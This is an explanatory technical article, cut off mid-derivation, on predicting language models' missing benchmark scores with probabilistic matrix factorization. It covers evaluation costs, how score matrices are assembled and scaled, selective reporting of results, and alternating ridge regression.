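# Predicting a language model's benchmark scores from its other scores with probabilistic matrix factorization

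## The prediction problem

Benchmark score prediction means estimating how well an AI model would do on a test it hasn't been run on, using its own and other models' results on other tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers and outside testers run language models (AI systems that read and write text) on benchmarks in mathematics, coding, science, web search and other areas, and publish the scores. There are now far more benchmarks than anyone has the money or time to run. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found scores for only 23.3% of the possible pairs. The share was 7.6% before they dropped the models and benchmarks with the fewest results.

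Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 with 43 rows of benchmark results. Suppose a team has run its own new model on ten of those 43. Can it infer the other 33 scores from those ten and the scores of earlier models, or does it have to run the remaining tests?

Inferring a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others is plausible because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, but the inference can be badly wrong. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, ran the leading models on the nine benchmarks of its Intelligence Index in October 2026 and found that no model led on all nine. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score, 67%, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where a model works at a computer's command line. That score would have been a poor guide to its result on Terminal-Bench-Science, which sets scientific research tasks in the same kind of environment.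 There it scored 34%, against 63% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

### What an evaluation costs

Predicting scores is useful because running benchmarks is expensive. Many of the newest are agent benchmarks, in which the model works through each task in many steps, reading files, running commands and correcting itself. Each step requires another paid call to the model. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page of measurements on the model that Anthropic released in November 2026, reports an average of $26.54 and 44.1 minutes per task on the Intelligence Index. The model wrote 275 million tokens (fragments of words) during the evaluation. At the list price of $40 per million, this output alone cost $11,000.

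Running a single benchmark is cheaper, but it can still cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. Using prices from a public leaderboard in June 2026, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *EarlyEval* that one pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, cost between $715 and $935 depending on the model. A pass over SWE-bench Multimodal, its counterpart with images, cost up to $2,270. A team tuning an agent may repeat such a pass dozens of times. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on a full table of results for nine models and nine benchmarks. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), running everything eight times to measure how much the scores vary between runs would raise that to about $320,000.

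These prices vary widely. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), a study of eight agent benchmarks, puts the median cost of running one agent on all eight at roughly $800. At the low end, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Predict Performance of Large Models across Vision-Language Tasks?*, estimate that running a small model with seven billion parameters on 50 benchmarks of questions about images takes about 20 hours on one graphics processor. That is perhaps $50 of rented time, which leaves little reason to predict the scores instead of measuring them, so the case for prediction depends on the expensive cells of the score matrix.

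### A small example

The scores below are invented. They are percentages, and a dash marks a test that nobody has run.

| | Maths | Science | Coding | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 78 | 70 | 45 |
| Model B | 70 | 70 | 50 | – |
| Model C | 50 | 41 | – | 60 |
| Model D | 30 | – | 20 | 40 |

The table is a score matrix, with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Maths, for example, might be a set of 200 problems with known answers. Accuracy is the percentage of questions a model gets right, so Model A's score of 90 on Maths means it solved 180 of the 200. Some real benchmarks use other scales, such as chess-style ratings based on wins. Each cell is one model-benchmark pair. Thirteen of the 16 cells are observed, including Model A on Maths. The missing cells are Model B on Search, Model C on Coding and Model D on Science. Matrix completion means estimating the missing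 cells from the observed ones.

One way to predict a missing score is to use latent factors, a few learned numbers for each model and each benchmark whose products approximate the scores. If Models A, B, C and D have the numbers 9, 7, 5 and 3, and Maths has the number 10, the products match the Maths scores exactly. If Science has the number 9, the products for A, B and C are 81, 63 and 45, close to the measured scores of 78, 70 and 41, and the predicted Science score for Model D is 3 × 9 = 27. The factors are called "latent" because nobody measures them. Instead, a computer searches for the values whose products come closest to the known scores. Probabilistic matrix factorization (PMF) also assumes that the factors and the noise in the scores follow Gaussian distributions, or bell curves.

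If each model and each benchmark has only one number, and all the numbers are positive, the predicted scores must put the models in the same order on every benchmark. Model C beats Model A on Search, which breaks that order. The predictions can fit this result if each model and each benchmark gets a second number and the two products are added together. The person fitting the factorization chooses its rank, which is how many numbers each model and each benchmark gets.

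Correlation measures how closely two columns follow a linear relation, from +1 (they rise and fall together) through 0 (no linear relation) to −1 (one rises as the other falls). Three models have both Maths and Science scores. Their Maths scores lie 20, 0 and −20 points from the average, and their Science scores lie 15, 7 and −22 points from theirs. Multiplying each pair and adding the products gives 740. Dividing that by the square root of the two sums of squares multiplied together, √(800 × 758), or about 779, gives a correlation of 0.95. For Maths and Search, the same calculation over models A, C and D gives 0.05. Three models are too few to establish that a Maths score predicts Science well and Search hardly at all, as these correlations suggest. Real benchmark data has a similar shortage. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that two benchmarks in their matrix often have only 5 to 12 models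 in common.

Two common measures of prediction error are the median absolute error and the root-mean-square error (RMSE). Suppose someone runs the three missing tests and finds that the predictions were off by 2 points for D on Science, 4 for C on Coding and 20 for B on Search. The median absolute error is the middle value, 4 points, so at least half of the predictions are off by 4 points or less. The RMSE is the square root of the average squared error, √((4 + 16 + 400) / 3), or 11.8 points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos prefer the median because a few large errors can dominate the RMSE. The median makes sense for describing typical accuracy, but someone about to skip the Search test has more reason to care about the 20-point error.

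### From film ratings to language models

The method comes from film recommendation. A company has a nearly empty table of customers' film ratings and wants to predict how each customer would rate the films they haven't seen. The method assumes that people who agree on some films tend to agree on others, so it needs only the ratings, not descriptions of the films. Mnih and Salakhutdinov (2007), in *Probabilistic Matrix Factorization*, developed PMF for Netflix's ratings, a large, sparse and lopsided data set in which many customers had rated very few films. Combined with a different kind of model, PMF had an error nearly 7% lower than that of Netflix's own system.

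*Crowdsourced Task Routing via Matrix Factorization* (Jung and Lease, 2013) moved from predicting taste to predicting accuracy. It replaced customers with paid online workers and films with tasks, and predicted how accurately a worker would do a task from the worker's record on other tasks. It measured the similarity of two tasks by the correlation between workers' accuracies on them. For language models, task similarity is the correlation between models' scores on two benchmarks. Because it depends on scores and not subject matter, two coding benchmarks can have low task similarity, and a maths benchmark and a science benchmark can have high task similarity.

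Zhang, Liu and colleagues then applied the idea to language models in *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models* (2024). They assembled a matrix of 72 models and 29 tasks from papers, technical reports and leaderboards, with 56% of the entries filled. Zhao and colleagues applied PMF itself to 108 models that handle both images and text, on 176 data sets. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (October 2026) tries a general-purpose completion model on four tables of benchmark scores.

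The analogy with films is loose because a missing benchmark score can usually be obtained by paying to run the benchmark, whereas a customer who never watches a film never rates it. Predicting a score must therefore always be compared with paying to measure it.

### What "unseen" can mean

In papers on the subject, predicting "unseen" scores can mean any of four tasks of very different difficulty. Adding a new Model E and a new benchmark called Law to the example illustrates all four.

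- A missing cell whose row and column are both well filled, like D on Science (in a larger table). This is the easy case, because plenty of other scores pin down both the model's factors and the benchmark's. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from everything else, their median absolute error was 4.6 points.
- A new model with a few scores: Model E has run Maths and Coding and nothing else. This is fairly easy if the few are well chosen, because the scores of older models already fix the benchmarks' factors and only E's own remain to be found. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, found scores so strongly correlated across benchmarks that a small selection largely determines the rest.
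- A new benchmark that a few models have run: only A and B have taken Law. This is hard, because two scores cannot show whether Law ranks models the way Maths does or the way Search does.
- A new benchmark that nobody has run. Matrix completion is no help here, because an empty column contains no evidence about the benchmark's factors.

PMF has the same weakness with a sparse column as with a sparse row. Zhao and colleagues observe that it tends to predict something near the average for any model or data set with very few scores. This pull towards the average is called shrinkage. In practice, the owner of a new model can choose which benchmarks to run on it, while somebody who finds a new benchmark in a paper has scores only for the models its makers tried. If those were all leading models with similar scores, the column gives little evidence of how weaker ones would do.

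A forecaster needs information from outside the matrix to predict scores in the empty column. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) explores one source, a written description of the benchmark, which a language model uses to forecast the score. This kind of prediction can fail in different ways from matrix factorization, so an error of 4.6 points on cells in well-filled parts of the matrix is not evidence of how accurate these forecasts are.

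### Running a sample of the questions

Matrix completion is easy to confuse with another way to save money, which is to run the model on only part of the benchmark. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two. In what it calls query-efficient evaluation, the model answers some of a benchmark's questions and the tester estimates its score on the full set. In score completion, the model answers none of them, and the tester estimates its score from other benchmarks and other models.

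Testing a model on a random sample of a benchmark's questions gives an error that shrinks as the sample grows. If the model would get 50% on a large benchmark, its score has a standard error of 5 points on 100 random questions and 2.5 points on 400. In score completion, however, more testing on other benchmarks can't remove the error that comes from whatever is specific to the benchmark being predicted.

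A well-supported prediction seems to be about as accurate as a score from a small sample of questions, somewhere between a handful and several dozen. Helm and colleagues compared sampling with prediction on 93 models and 18 tasks from HELM, a large public evaluation suite. Scores from eight sampled questions per task were off by 9.2 points on average. Low-rank matrix completion, with half of the cells filled and no questions run on the target, was off by 10.5. With only ten models and a fifth of the cells filled, its error roughly doubled, to 20.8. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report a median error of 4.6 points, which is about what a random sample of 54 questions would give for a model that would score 50%. These comparisons are rough and span different data sets.

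Predicting a score saves little money on a traditional question-and-answer benchmark, where running several dozen questions costs almost nothing. Testers can also choose a small set of informative questions. Hugging Face cites a method that cut MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. Agent benchmarks can be shortened only by a factor of 2 to 3.5, according to the same article, and some are already small. Terminal-Bench-Science, for example, has 70 tasks. At the average price for Claude Fable 5.2, fifty tasks cost more than $1,300, so a free prediction about as accurate as running them would be useful.

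Most methods for choosing questions also require question-by-question results from many earlier models, which developers seldom publish, whereas matrix completion needs only the final scores. However, testing a model on a sample of questions gives the tester actual answers to read, including the failures, which a predicted score does not provide. A team can combine the two approaches by running a sample of the questions from a few benchmarks, entering the resulting scores in the matrix, and predicting the remaining scores.

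## Assembling the score matrix

The scores for a matrix are spread across company announcements, technical reports and leaderboards, and one model can have two different scores on the same benchmark. Whoever builds the matrix has to decide where to look, which score to keep, and when a model or benchmark has too few scores to include. Zeng and Papailiopoulos documented these decisions for the matrix used in BenchPress, their score predictor.

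### Collecting the scores

They began with a short list of prominent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For each, they searched the release blog post, the system card (the developer's report on a model's abilities and risks), the technical report and the model's page on Hugging Face. These documents usually include a few competitors' scores, so they added each competitor to the list and searched its documents too, until no new models turned up. Then they filled in missing scores from a fixed set of leaderboards, such as Epoch AI, LiveBench and LMArena.

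When sources disagreed, the release post took precedence, followed by the system card, the technical report, the Hugging Face page and the leaderboards. Between sources of equal rank, the newer one took precedence. In a sample record, GPT-5.2's score on AIME 2025, a maths contest with 30 problems, is 100 in its release post and 99 in a model card. The matrix uses the 100, and the record keeps the 99 as an alternative.

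This order has the drawback of putting a developer's own figure ahead of an outsider's. Zeng and Papailiopoulos concede that developers' figures may be too optimistic, and *GardenBench* (2026) notes that outside researchers have reported lower scores than developers on some benchmarks. It isn't entirely clear how much of the matrix this affects. According to the paper's text, roughly half the scores come from outside the model's own provider, but according to a chart caption, about four in five come from the provider's own materials. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the chart also counts scores that one developer published for a competitor's model.

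### Near-duplicate rows and columns

Many models now have adjustable reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on a problem before answering, so one model can appear in the sources under several settings. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept one setting per model, usually the one its developer features most, and one column per benchmark family. If a model had no score on the main version of a benchmark, they sometimes filled the cell with its score on another version that used the same scale. This merging reduced the number of models from 188 to 181, benchmarks from 316 to 304, and scores from 4,493 to 4,177.

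Near-duplicate rows make a test of the predictor too easy. Suppose the small example had a fifth row for Model A at a slightly lower effort setting, with scores of 89, 77, 69 and 44. If the tester hides Model A's Science score of 78, the predictor can nearly copy the 77 from the new row. The one-point error would not show how accurate the predictor is for a model without a near-duplicate. Duplicate columns cause the same problem, and they also make the matrix look simpler than it is, because a copied column needs no new latent factor.

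Some near-duplicate columns remained after the merging. The final list includes Humanity's Last Exam twice, once with all 2,500 questions and once with only the 2,158 text-only ones. It also includes both MATH and MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of other benchmarks. Prediction error for a benchmark without such closely related columns is probably larger than the median for the whole matrix.

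### Setting a minimum number of scores

After the merging, the matrix was still only 7.6% full. Zeng and Papailiopoulos then dropped every model with fewer than 15 scores and every benchmark with fewer than 8. They repeated both steps until there was nothing left to drop, because dropping a benchmark can leave some models with fewer than 15 scores. The final matrix had 84 models, 133 benchmarks and 2,604 scores.

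They also tried other minimums. The last column below is BenchPress's median absolute error, in points, on held-out scores from each version of the matrix.

| Minimum per model | Minimum per benchmark | Models | Benchmarks | Scores | Filled | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 181 | 304 | 4,177 | 7.6% | 4.92 |
| 10 | 16 | 112 | 70 | 2,246 | 28.6% | 4.79 |
| 15 | 8 | 84 | 133 | 2,604 | 23.3% | 4.63 |
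| 15 | 12 | 61 | 81 | 1,811 | 36.7% | 3.92 |
| 15 | 16 | 53 | 53 | 1,337 | 47.6% | 3.83 |
| 20 | 8 | 49 | 110 | 1,885 | 35.0% | 4.05 |
| 20 | 12 | 41 | 69 | 1,353 | 47.8% | 3.91 |

With minimums of 20 and 16, no scores remain. The small example shows how this can happen. Requiring at least four scores per model removes B, C and D, which leaves each benchmark with one score. Requiring at least two scores per benchmark then removes all the remaining scores.

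Each version of the matrix is tested on its own remaining scores, so the errors further down the table may be lower partly because stricter filtering discarded the cells that were hardest to predict. The lower errors don't show that filtering makes the same predictions more accurate. About 62% of the scores in the unfiltered matrix belong to the 84 models and 133 benchmarks that survive the main filter, so a test that hides known scores will mostly hide those. The 4.92 error in the first row is therefore not evidence that BenchPress could fill the missing 92% of that matrix to within five points.

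### Mixed test conditions

Two scores in the same column may have been measured quite differently. A model's output is partly random, so running it twice with identical prompts can change its score by 1 to 3 points, according to Zeng and Papailiopoulos. Changing the harness, the software that puts the questions to the model and marks its answers, can shift a score by more than 5 points. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 on the knowledge test MMLU with one harness and 48.8 with another.

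Scores also depend on the prompt. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) reports that details of a prompt containing worked examples can move the same model's score on the same task from 30% to 80%. Both of these extreme cases involve models from early 2023 or before, so they are a poor guide to how much a current model's score would move. Reasoning effort is a more recent source of variation, which Zeng and Papailiopoulos list among the differences between sources but don't quantify.

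Scores on agent benchmarks also depend on the scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. Batzner and colleagues compared two scaffolds on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research. Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code substantially raised the accuracy of one of two Claude Opus models and lowered that of the other.

A shift in a single cell harms matrix completion more than a shift in a whole column. If a harness lowers every model's score on a benchmark by five points, the column's average absorbs the drop and prediction accuracy hardly changes. But if only one model's score drops, the factorization cannot distinguish the drop from a real weakness. The scaffold result is the more harmful kind of shift, since no single correction would fix both models' scores.

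Batzner and colleagues reran 14 benchmarks on three models and compared the results with official records. One model had official scores of zero on a reasoning task because its recorded answers were blank. In the rerun, the model produced answers and its scores were low but above zero.

Differences in how models are evaluated limit how accurate a prediction can be. A median error of 4.6 points is close to the difference that changing the evaluation harness can make. BenchPress also predicts a score consistent with publicly reported results, and a team using its own prompts and software may get a different one.

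### Why cells are empty

The usual mathematical guarantees for matrix completion rest on two assumptions, which *Causal Matrix Completion* (2021) states in general form. The full matrix must have a simple structure, such as low rank, and its entries must be missing completely at random, meaning that every cell has the same chance of being empty, regardless of its value and which other cells are empty.

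Benchmark scores violate the second assumption. The merged pool has 4,177 scores, an average of about 14 per benchmark. If the scores had been spread across the table at random, only about one benchmark in 25 would have had fewer than eight, but the filter removed 171 of the 304 benchmarks. Popular models on popular benchmarks account for a large share of the scores, and much of the rest of the table is empty.

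Some scores are missing because the model and the benchmark come from different years. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) assembled 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, with 246 of the 546 cells filled. The early models lack scores on benchmarks that didn't exist yet, such as GPQA and SWE-bench, and the later ones often lack scores on older tests that developers no longer report, such as HellaSwag.

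Selective publication is a more serious problem. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) explains the difference using a weaker condition called missing at random, which allows the chance that a cell is empty to depend on scores in the table but not on the missing score itself. The condition holds if a developer skips an old test because the model already has high published scores on similar ones, and fitting the observed scores by maximum likelihood still gives unbiased estimates. A developer who withholds a result because it is poor violates the condition.

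In the small example, the prediction for Model B on Search was off by 20 points. Suppose B's developer had run Search, got a bad score and left it out of the announcement. A tester could hide each of the 13 published scores in turn and predict them all well, but would miss the 20-point error because the test only includes scores that somebody chose to publish.

Outsiders can't see the withheld scores, so the size of this effect on benchmark data is unknown. It can be large in other kinds of data. Marlin and colleagues had 5,400 users of Yahoo's online radio rate ten songs picked at random, and compared these ratings with the same users' ratings of songs they had chosen to rate. Ratings of four and five stars were many times rarer for the random songs.

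In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) measured how a test is distorted when users choose which films to rate. They took a table of film ratings in which they knew every entry, revealed about 5% of it in a way that imitated real users' choices, and scored several deliberately flawed sets of predictions. One set was off by an average of 1.32 stars over the full table but only 0.39 on the revealed ratings. In another pair of sets, the worse predictions scored better on the revealed ratings.

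They divide each error by the probability that its cell was observed. An error in a cell with a 1-in-20 chance of being observed then counts 20 times, to make up for similar cells that stayed empty. This raised the estimate from 0.39 to 1.31, which is almost exactly right. But the tester needs to know or estimate those probabilities, and none can be zero. A model withdrawn before a benchmark existed has no chance of having a score on it, and the probability that a developer withholds a score may depend on the score itself, which outsiders can't see.

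*Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* trains a completion model on artificial tables with realistic gaps, where the chance of a gap sometimes depends on the hidden value. Zeng and Papailiopoulos left the uneven coverage as it was, arguing that a rough estimate of a model's score is enough to decide whether to run a test.

A team predicting scores for its own unreleased model is partly protected from selective reporting, because it knows all its own results. But the other rows of the matrix contain only the scores that other developers chose to publish. If those are mostly their better results, the column averages will be too high, and the team's predictions will tend to be too high.

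### One tester or many

Mixed conditions and selective publication largely disappear if one team runs all the evaluations. Liang and colleagues did this for HELM in 2022, testing 30 models on 42 scenarios (tasks in particular settings) with the same style of prompt throughout. Before that, the average model had results on 17.9% of the 16 core scenarios, and two well-known models had no data set in common in their original papers. HELM raised the coverage to 96.0%. The remaining gaps came from technical problems with particular models, and such gaps are much less harmful than those left by unpublished disappointing scores.

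Liang and colleagues' evaluation took 4,939 runs, $38,001 in fees to model providers and about 19,500 GPU hours. They acknowledge that even under uniform conditions, a prompt may suit some models better than others.

Every Eval Ever takes the opposite approach and collects whatever results exist, from papers, leaderboards and test logs, in one format. By May 2026 it had more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, which is less than half a percent of the possible model-benchmark pairs. It keeps conflicting results as separate records and notes whether the developer or somebody else ran the test. Many details are missing, though, and 98% of the rows don't name the service that ran the model.

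The dataset also needs cleaning before factorization. Its list of the most tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet", with 610 results, and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with 604. These look like the same model but would become two rows of the matrix unless merged.

The table compares some matrices built from such sources. Zeng and Papailiopoulos built the first four, and Smola built the last two.

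| Source | Models | Benchmarks | Filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchPress, May 2026 | 84 | 133 | 23.3% |
| BenchPress, August 2026 | 129 | 253 | 15.0% |
| HELM | 83 | 207 | 57% |
| Every Eval Ever | 653 | 498 | 7.7% |
| Nine leaderboards, merged by model name | 118 | 114 | 31.2% |
| MMLU, split into its subjects | 5,452 | 57 | 100% |

The share of BenchPress's score matrix that was filled in fell as the matrix grew. Between May and August, the unfiltered collection went from 188 models to 283 and from 316 benchmarks to 712. New benchmarks are arriving faster than anyone fills in their scores, so a matrix that is kept current will probably stay sparse.

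BenchPress's median error was about 2.9 points on both the HELM and the Every Eval Ever matrix, compared with 4.6 on its own matrix. Guessing each benchmark's median score was off by only 4.1 points on HELM, so HELM's scores were already easy to predict, and its uniform conditions don't explain the whole difference.

### Putting the scores on one scale

A model that goes from 90% to 95% on a test has halved its errors, while a model that goes from 50% to 55% has removed a tenth of them. Raw percentages treat the two gains as equal. Scores also bunch together near 100 on easy benchmarks and near 0 on hard ones, which is awkward for a method built on sums and products. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore replace each percentage s with its logit:

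logit(s) = ln(s / (100 − s))

The logit transform turns a score of 50% into 0, 90% into 2.20 and 95% into 2.94. The step from 90% to 95% is about 0.75, as large as the step from 50% to about 68%. Converting a prediction back always gives a score between 0% and 100%, so the predictor can't forecast a score of 104%.

Scores of exactly 0 and 100 have infinite logits, so the builder has to move them slightly inwards first. The size of this adjustment is arbitrary, but it affects the result. A perfect score becomes 4.6 if treated as 99 and 6.9 if treated as 99.9. The logit also magnifies luck near the ends of the scale. On a contest with 30 problems, going from 15 correct answers to 16 raises the logit by 0.13, but going from 28 to 29 raises it by 0.73. In the BenchPress comparison, the logit was among the best of seven transforms, but Smola found that it didn't help his main methods for choosing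 benchmarks.

The predictor then standardizes each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In the small example, the Maths scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30 have logits of 2.20, 0.85, 0 and −0.85, with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 1.12. The standardized values are 1.47, 0.27, −0.49 and −1.24. To turn a prediction back into a percentage, the predictor reverses the steps. A predicted value of 1 on Maths becomes a logit of 0.55 + 1.12 = 1.67, which corresponds to a score of 84%.

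Standardizing each column keeps those with the widest spread from dominating the fit. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that skipping this step made most methods worse, especially PMF. The mean and standard deviation must come only from scores available to the predictor, or information about the held-out scores leaks into the test.

Standardizing doesn't remove the effects of uneven coverage. A value of 0 in a benchmark's column means average among the models tested on it, which may be all the models or only the leading ones.

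Some benchmarks use chess-style ratings. Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, uses Elo ratings, and Codeforces rates performance in programming contests. Zeng and Papailiopoulos standardize these ratings but don't apply the logit, because ratings have no upper or lower limit for scores to bunch up near. An Elo rating already works like a logit, since each extra 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8.

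The builder also has to check the direction and units of every score. OmniDocBench, one of the 133 benchmarks, measures errors in reading documents, so lower is better. PMF can fit a reversed column by giving it negative factors, but a method that averages a model's standardized scores would count a good result as a bad one. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, depends on the unit it is averaged over. Batzner and colleagues calculated it for Llama-2-7B from a single set of predictions and got 5.47 when averaging over tokens and 8.79 over words.

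Elo ratings also need care when errors are combined across columns. An error of 20 Elo points is trivial because it changes the expected win rate only from 50% to 53%, while an error of 20 percentage points would make most predictions useless. If RMSE is calculated over all columns, a few ratings with errors in the dozens of points could outweigh the errors on all the percentage scores.

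## Fitting probabilistic matrix factorization

Once the scores are on one scale, we can fit PMF. It relies on a few assumptions about how scores arise, which Mnih and Salakhutdinov stated for film ratings and which apply unchanged to benchmark scores.

### The assumptions

Let xᵢⱼ be the standardized score of model i on benchmark j. Model i has a vector uᵢ of latent factors, and benchmark j has a vector vⱼ of the same length, whose entries are often called loadings. The dot product uᵢ·vⱼ is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For example, the vectors (0.9, 0.2) and (1.0, −0.5) give 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.8.

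PMF assumes that

xᵢⱼ ~ N(uᵢ·vⱼ, σ²) for every observed cell

uᵢ ~ N(0, σᵤ²I) for every model

vⱼ ~ N(0, σᵥ²I) for every benchmark

Here N(a, b) is a Gaussian distribution with mean a and variance b. In the first line, each score is the product of its two vectors plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². The noise covers everything the factors leave out, including luck in a particular run and any skill that matters only on that benchmark. The other two lines are the priors. Before using any scores, PMF treats factors near zero as more likely than large ones. The identity matrix I means that the factors in a vector are independent and have the same variance.

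The first line gives every cell the same noise variance, which is doubtful for benchmarks. If a model is expected to get half the answers right, its score has a standard error of 9 points on a contest with 30 problems and 1 point on a test with 2,500 questions. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) describes giving each cell a confidence weight so that unreliable entries influence the fit less, but BenchPress weights all cells equally.

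Gaussian noise is also unbounded, while a percentage score must lie between 0 and 100. BenchPress addresses this by taking the logit of each score. Mnih and Salakhutdinov instead left the ratings on a bounded scale and passed the product uᵢ·vⱼ through a logistic function, the inverse of the logit, so that every prediction falls in the valid range. In their version, the noise is as large near 100% as it is at 50%. On the logit scale, noise of 0.5 moves a score of 50% by about 12 points but a score of 95% by only 2 or 3, which is closer to how benchmark scores behave.

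A more principled approach would replace the Gaussian with a distribution designed for bounded scores. *BayesAME* (2026), which estimates a model's benchmark result from some of the questions, tried such a distribution but returned to the Gaussian. The approximations needed for the bounded distribution were slow and made the estimates worse.

### Why the most probable factors minimize a penalized error

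By Bayes' rule, the probability of a set of factors given the scores is proportional to the probability of the scores given those factors, multiplied by the prior probability of the factors. A Gaussian density is proportional to exp(−(x − mean)² / 2σ²), so taking the logarithm turns each density into a squared distance and the product over all cells into a sum:

ln p(U, V | X) = −(1/2σ²) Σ(xᵢⱼ − uᵢ·vⱼ)² − (1/2σᵤ²) Σ|uᵢ|² − (1/2σᵥ²) Σ|vⱼ|² + constant

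U, V and X stand for all the model vectors, all the benchmark vectors and all the observed scores. The first sum runs over the observed cells only, so missing cells have no effect on it. The term |uᵢ|² is the sum of the squares of a model's factors. With the variances fixed, multiplying everything by −2σ² turns the search for the highest probability into a search for the lowest value of

E = Σ(xᵢⱼ − uᵢ·vⱼ)² + λᵤ Σ|uᵢ|² + λᵥ Σ|vⱼ|²

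where λᵤ = σ²/σᵤ² and λᵥ = σ²/σᵥ².

The most probable factors therefore minimize the squared error plus a penalty on large factors. The weight of the penalty is the noise variance divided by the prior variance. Noisier scores are weaker evidence for an extreme factor, so the penalty is stronger. The penalty is weaker when the prior is wide, because large factors are then less surprising.

Jung and Lease give a different weight, the standard deviation of the prior divided by that of the noise. This ratio is inverted, so the penalty gets weaker as the scores get noisier. With a noise variance of 0.25 and a prior variance of 1, the correct weight is 0.25, and theirs is 1/0.5 = 2. The error probably didn't affect their results, because they chose the weight by cross-validation (fitting on some of the data and testing on the rest) and not from the formula.

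The true variances are unknown, so the usual practice is to try several penalty weights and keep the one that best predicts held-out scores. Mnih and Salakhutdinov compared penalties on Netflix's ratings, using ten factors. With no penalty, the RMSE on held-out ratings fell to 0.9258 stars during fitting, then rose as the factors began to match noise. A moderate penalty lowered it to 0.9253, but one ten times as strong lowered it only to 0.9430. Estimating the variances together with the factors gave the lowest RMSE, 0.9197.

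### Why ordinary singular value decomposition does not work

Singular value decomposition (SVD) is the standard way to find the low-rank matrix closest to a given one. If every entry were observed and the priors were infinitely wide, so that the penalty vanished, PMF would give the same answer as SVD. But SVD is undefined when entries are missing, as Koren and colleagues point out.

Filling in the missing scores first makes SVD possible but distorts the result. In the small example, Model D has no Science score. The other three models average 63 on Science, so filling the gap with the average would give D a 63, although D scored only 30 on Maths and 20 on Coding. SVD would then fit the factors to that 63 as if it were a measured score. In BenchPress's matrix, more than three quarters of the entries would be filled-in values like this one.

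Measuring error only on the observed scores avoids having to fill in the missing ones. But it makes the problem much harder, because the error can then have several local minima and standard SVD software can't minimize it.

Another option, Soft-Impute, uses repeated SVDs. It fills in the missing scores with rough guesses, computes a low-rank SVD, replaces the guesses with the SVD's values, and repeats the last two steps until the values stop changing. In one version, each round also shrinks the singular values, which measure the strength of each component. *Matrix Completion and Low-Rank SVD via Fast Alternating Least Squares* (Hastie, Mazumder and colleagues, 2014) explains that this version solves the same problem as the penalized factorization if both penalties have the same weight and the factorization has enough factors. The two methods can give different answers when the number of factors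 is capped at a low number such as two.

### Alternating ridge regression

The error E is hard to minimize over both sets of vectors at once, but easy over one set if the other stays fixed. Alternating least squares makes use of this:

1. Give every benchmark a vector of random numbers.
2. Hold the benchmark vectors fixed. For each model, compute uᵢ = (Σvⱼvⱼᵀ + λᵤI)⁻¹ Σxᵢⱼvⱼ, summing over the benchmarks on which that model has a score.
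3. Hold the model vectors fixed. For each benchmark, compute vⱼ = (Σuᵢuᵢᵀ + λᵥI)⁻¹ Σxᵢⱼuᵢ, summing over the models that have a score on it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the predictions stop changing.

Each calculation in step 2 is a ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. The model's scores are the outcomes, the benchmarks' loadings are the predictors, and the model's factors are the coefficients. Each model needs its own regression because each has run a different set of benchmarks. BenchPress has two factors, so one round on its matrix takes 84 + 133 = 217 regressions with two unknowns each, which takes little compute.

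If there is only one factor, the formula in step 2 reduces to

uᵢ = Σvⱼxᵢⱼ / (Σvⱼ² + λᵤ)

The penalty also keeps the regression solvable for a model with very few scores. Infinitely many pairs of factors would fit a single score exactly, but only one pair minimizes the error plus the penalty on the factors' size.

Neither step can increase E, so the procedure converges, but it may converge to a local minimum that depends on the random start. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore run BenchPress from ten random starts and average the completed matrices.

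They average predictions rather than factors because two runs can make the same predictions with very different factors, and averaging those factors would give meaningless results. Reversing the sign of every model's factor and every benchmark's loading leaves all the products unchanged, as does rotating all the vectors together when there are two or more factors. For the same reason, a model's second factor has no fixed meaning, such as "coding ability", until somebody chooses a rotation and checks which benchmarks load on it.

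Mnih and Salakhutdinov used gradient descent instead, which repeatedly adjusts all the factors slightly to reduce the error. This suited their dataset of 100 million ratings, but the choice of method makes little practical difference for a table of a few thousand scores.

### A new model with two known scores

Suppose earlier models have already fixed the loadings of three benchmarks on a single factor at 1.0, 0.8 and 0.9. The noise variance is 0.25 and the prior variance is 1, so λᵤ is 0.25. A new model has run the first two benchmarks and scored 1.2 and 0.7 in standardized units, meaning 1.2 and 0.7 standard deviations above the average. Its factor is

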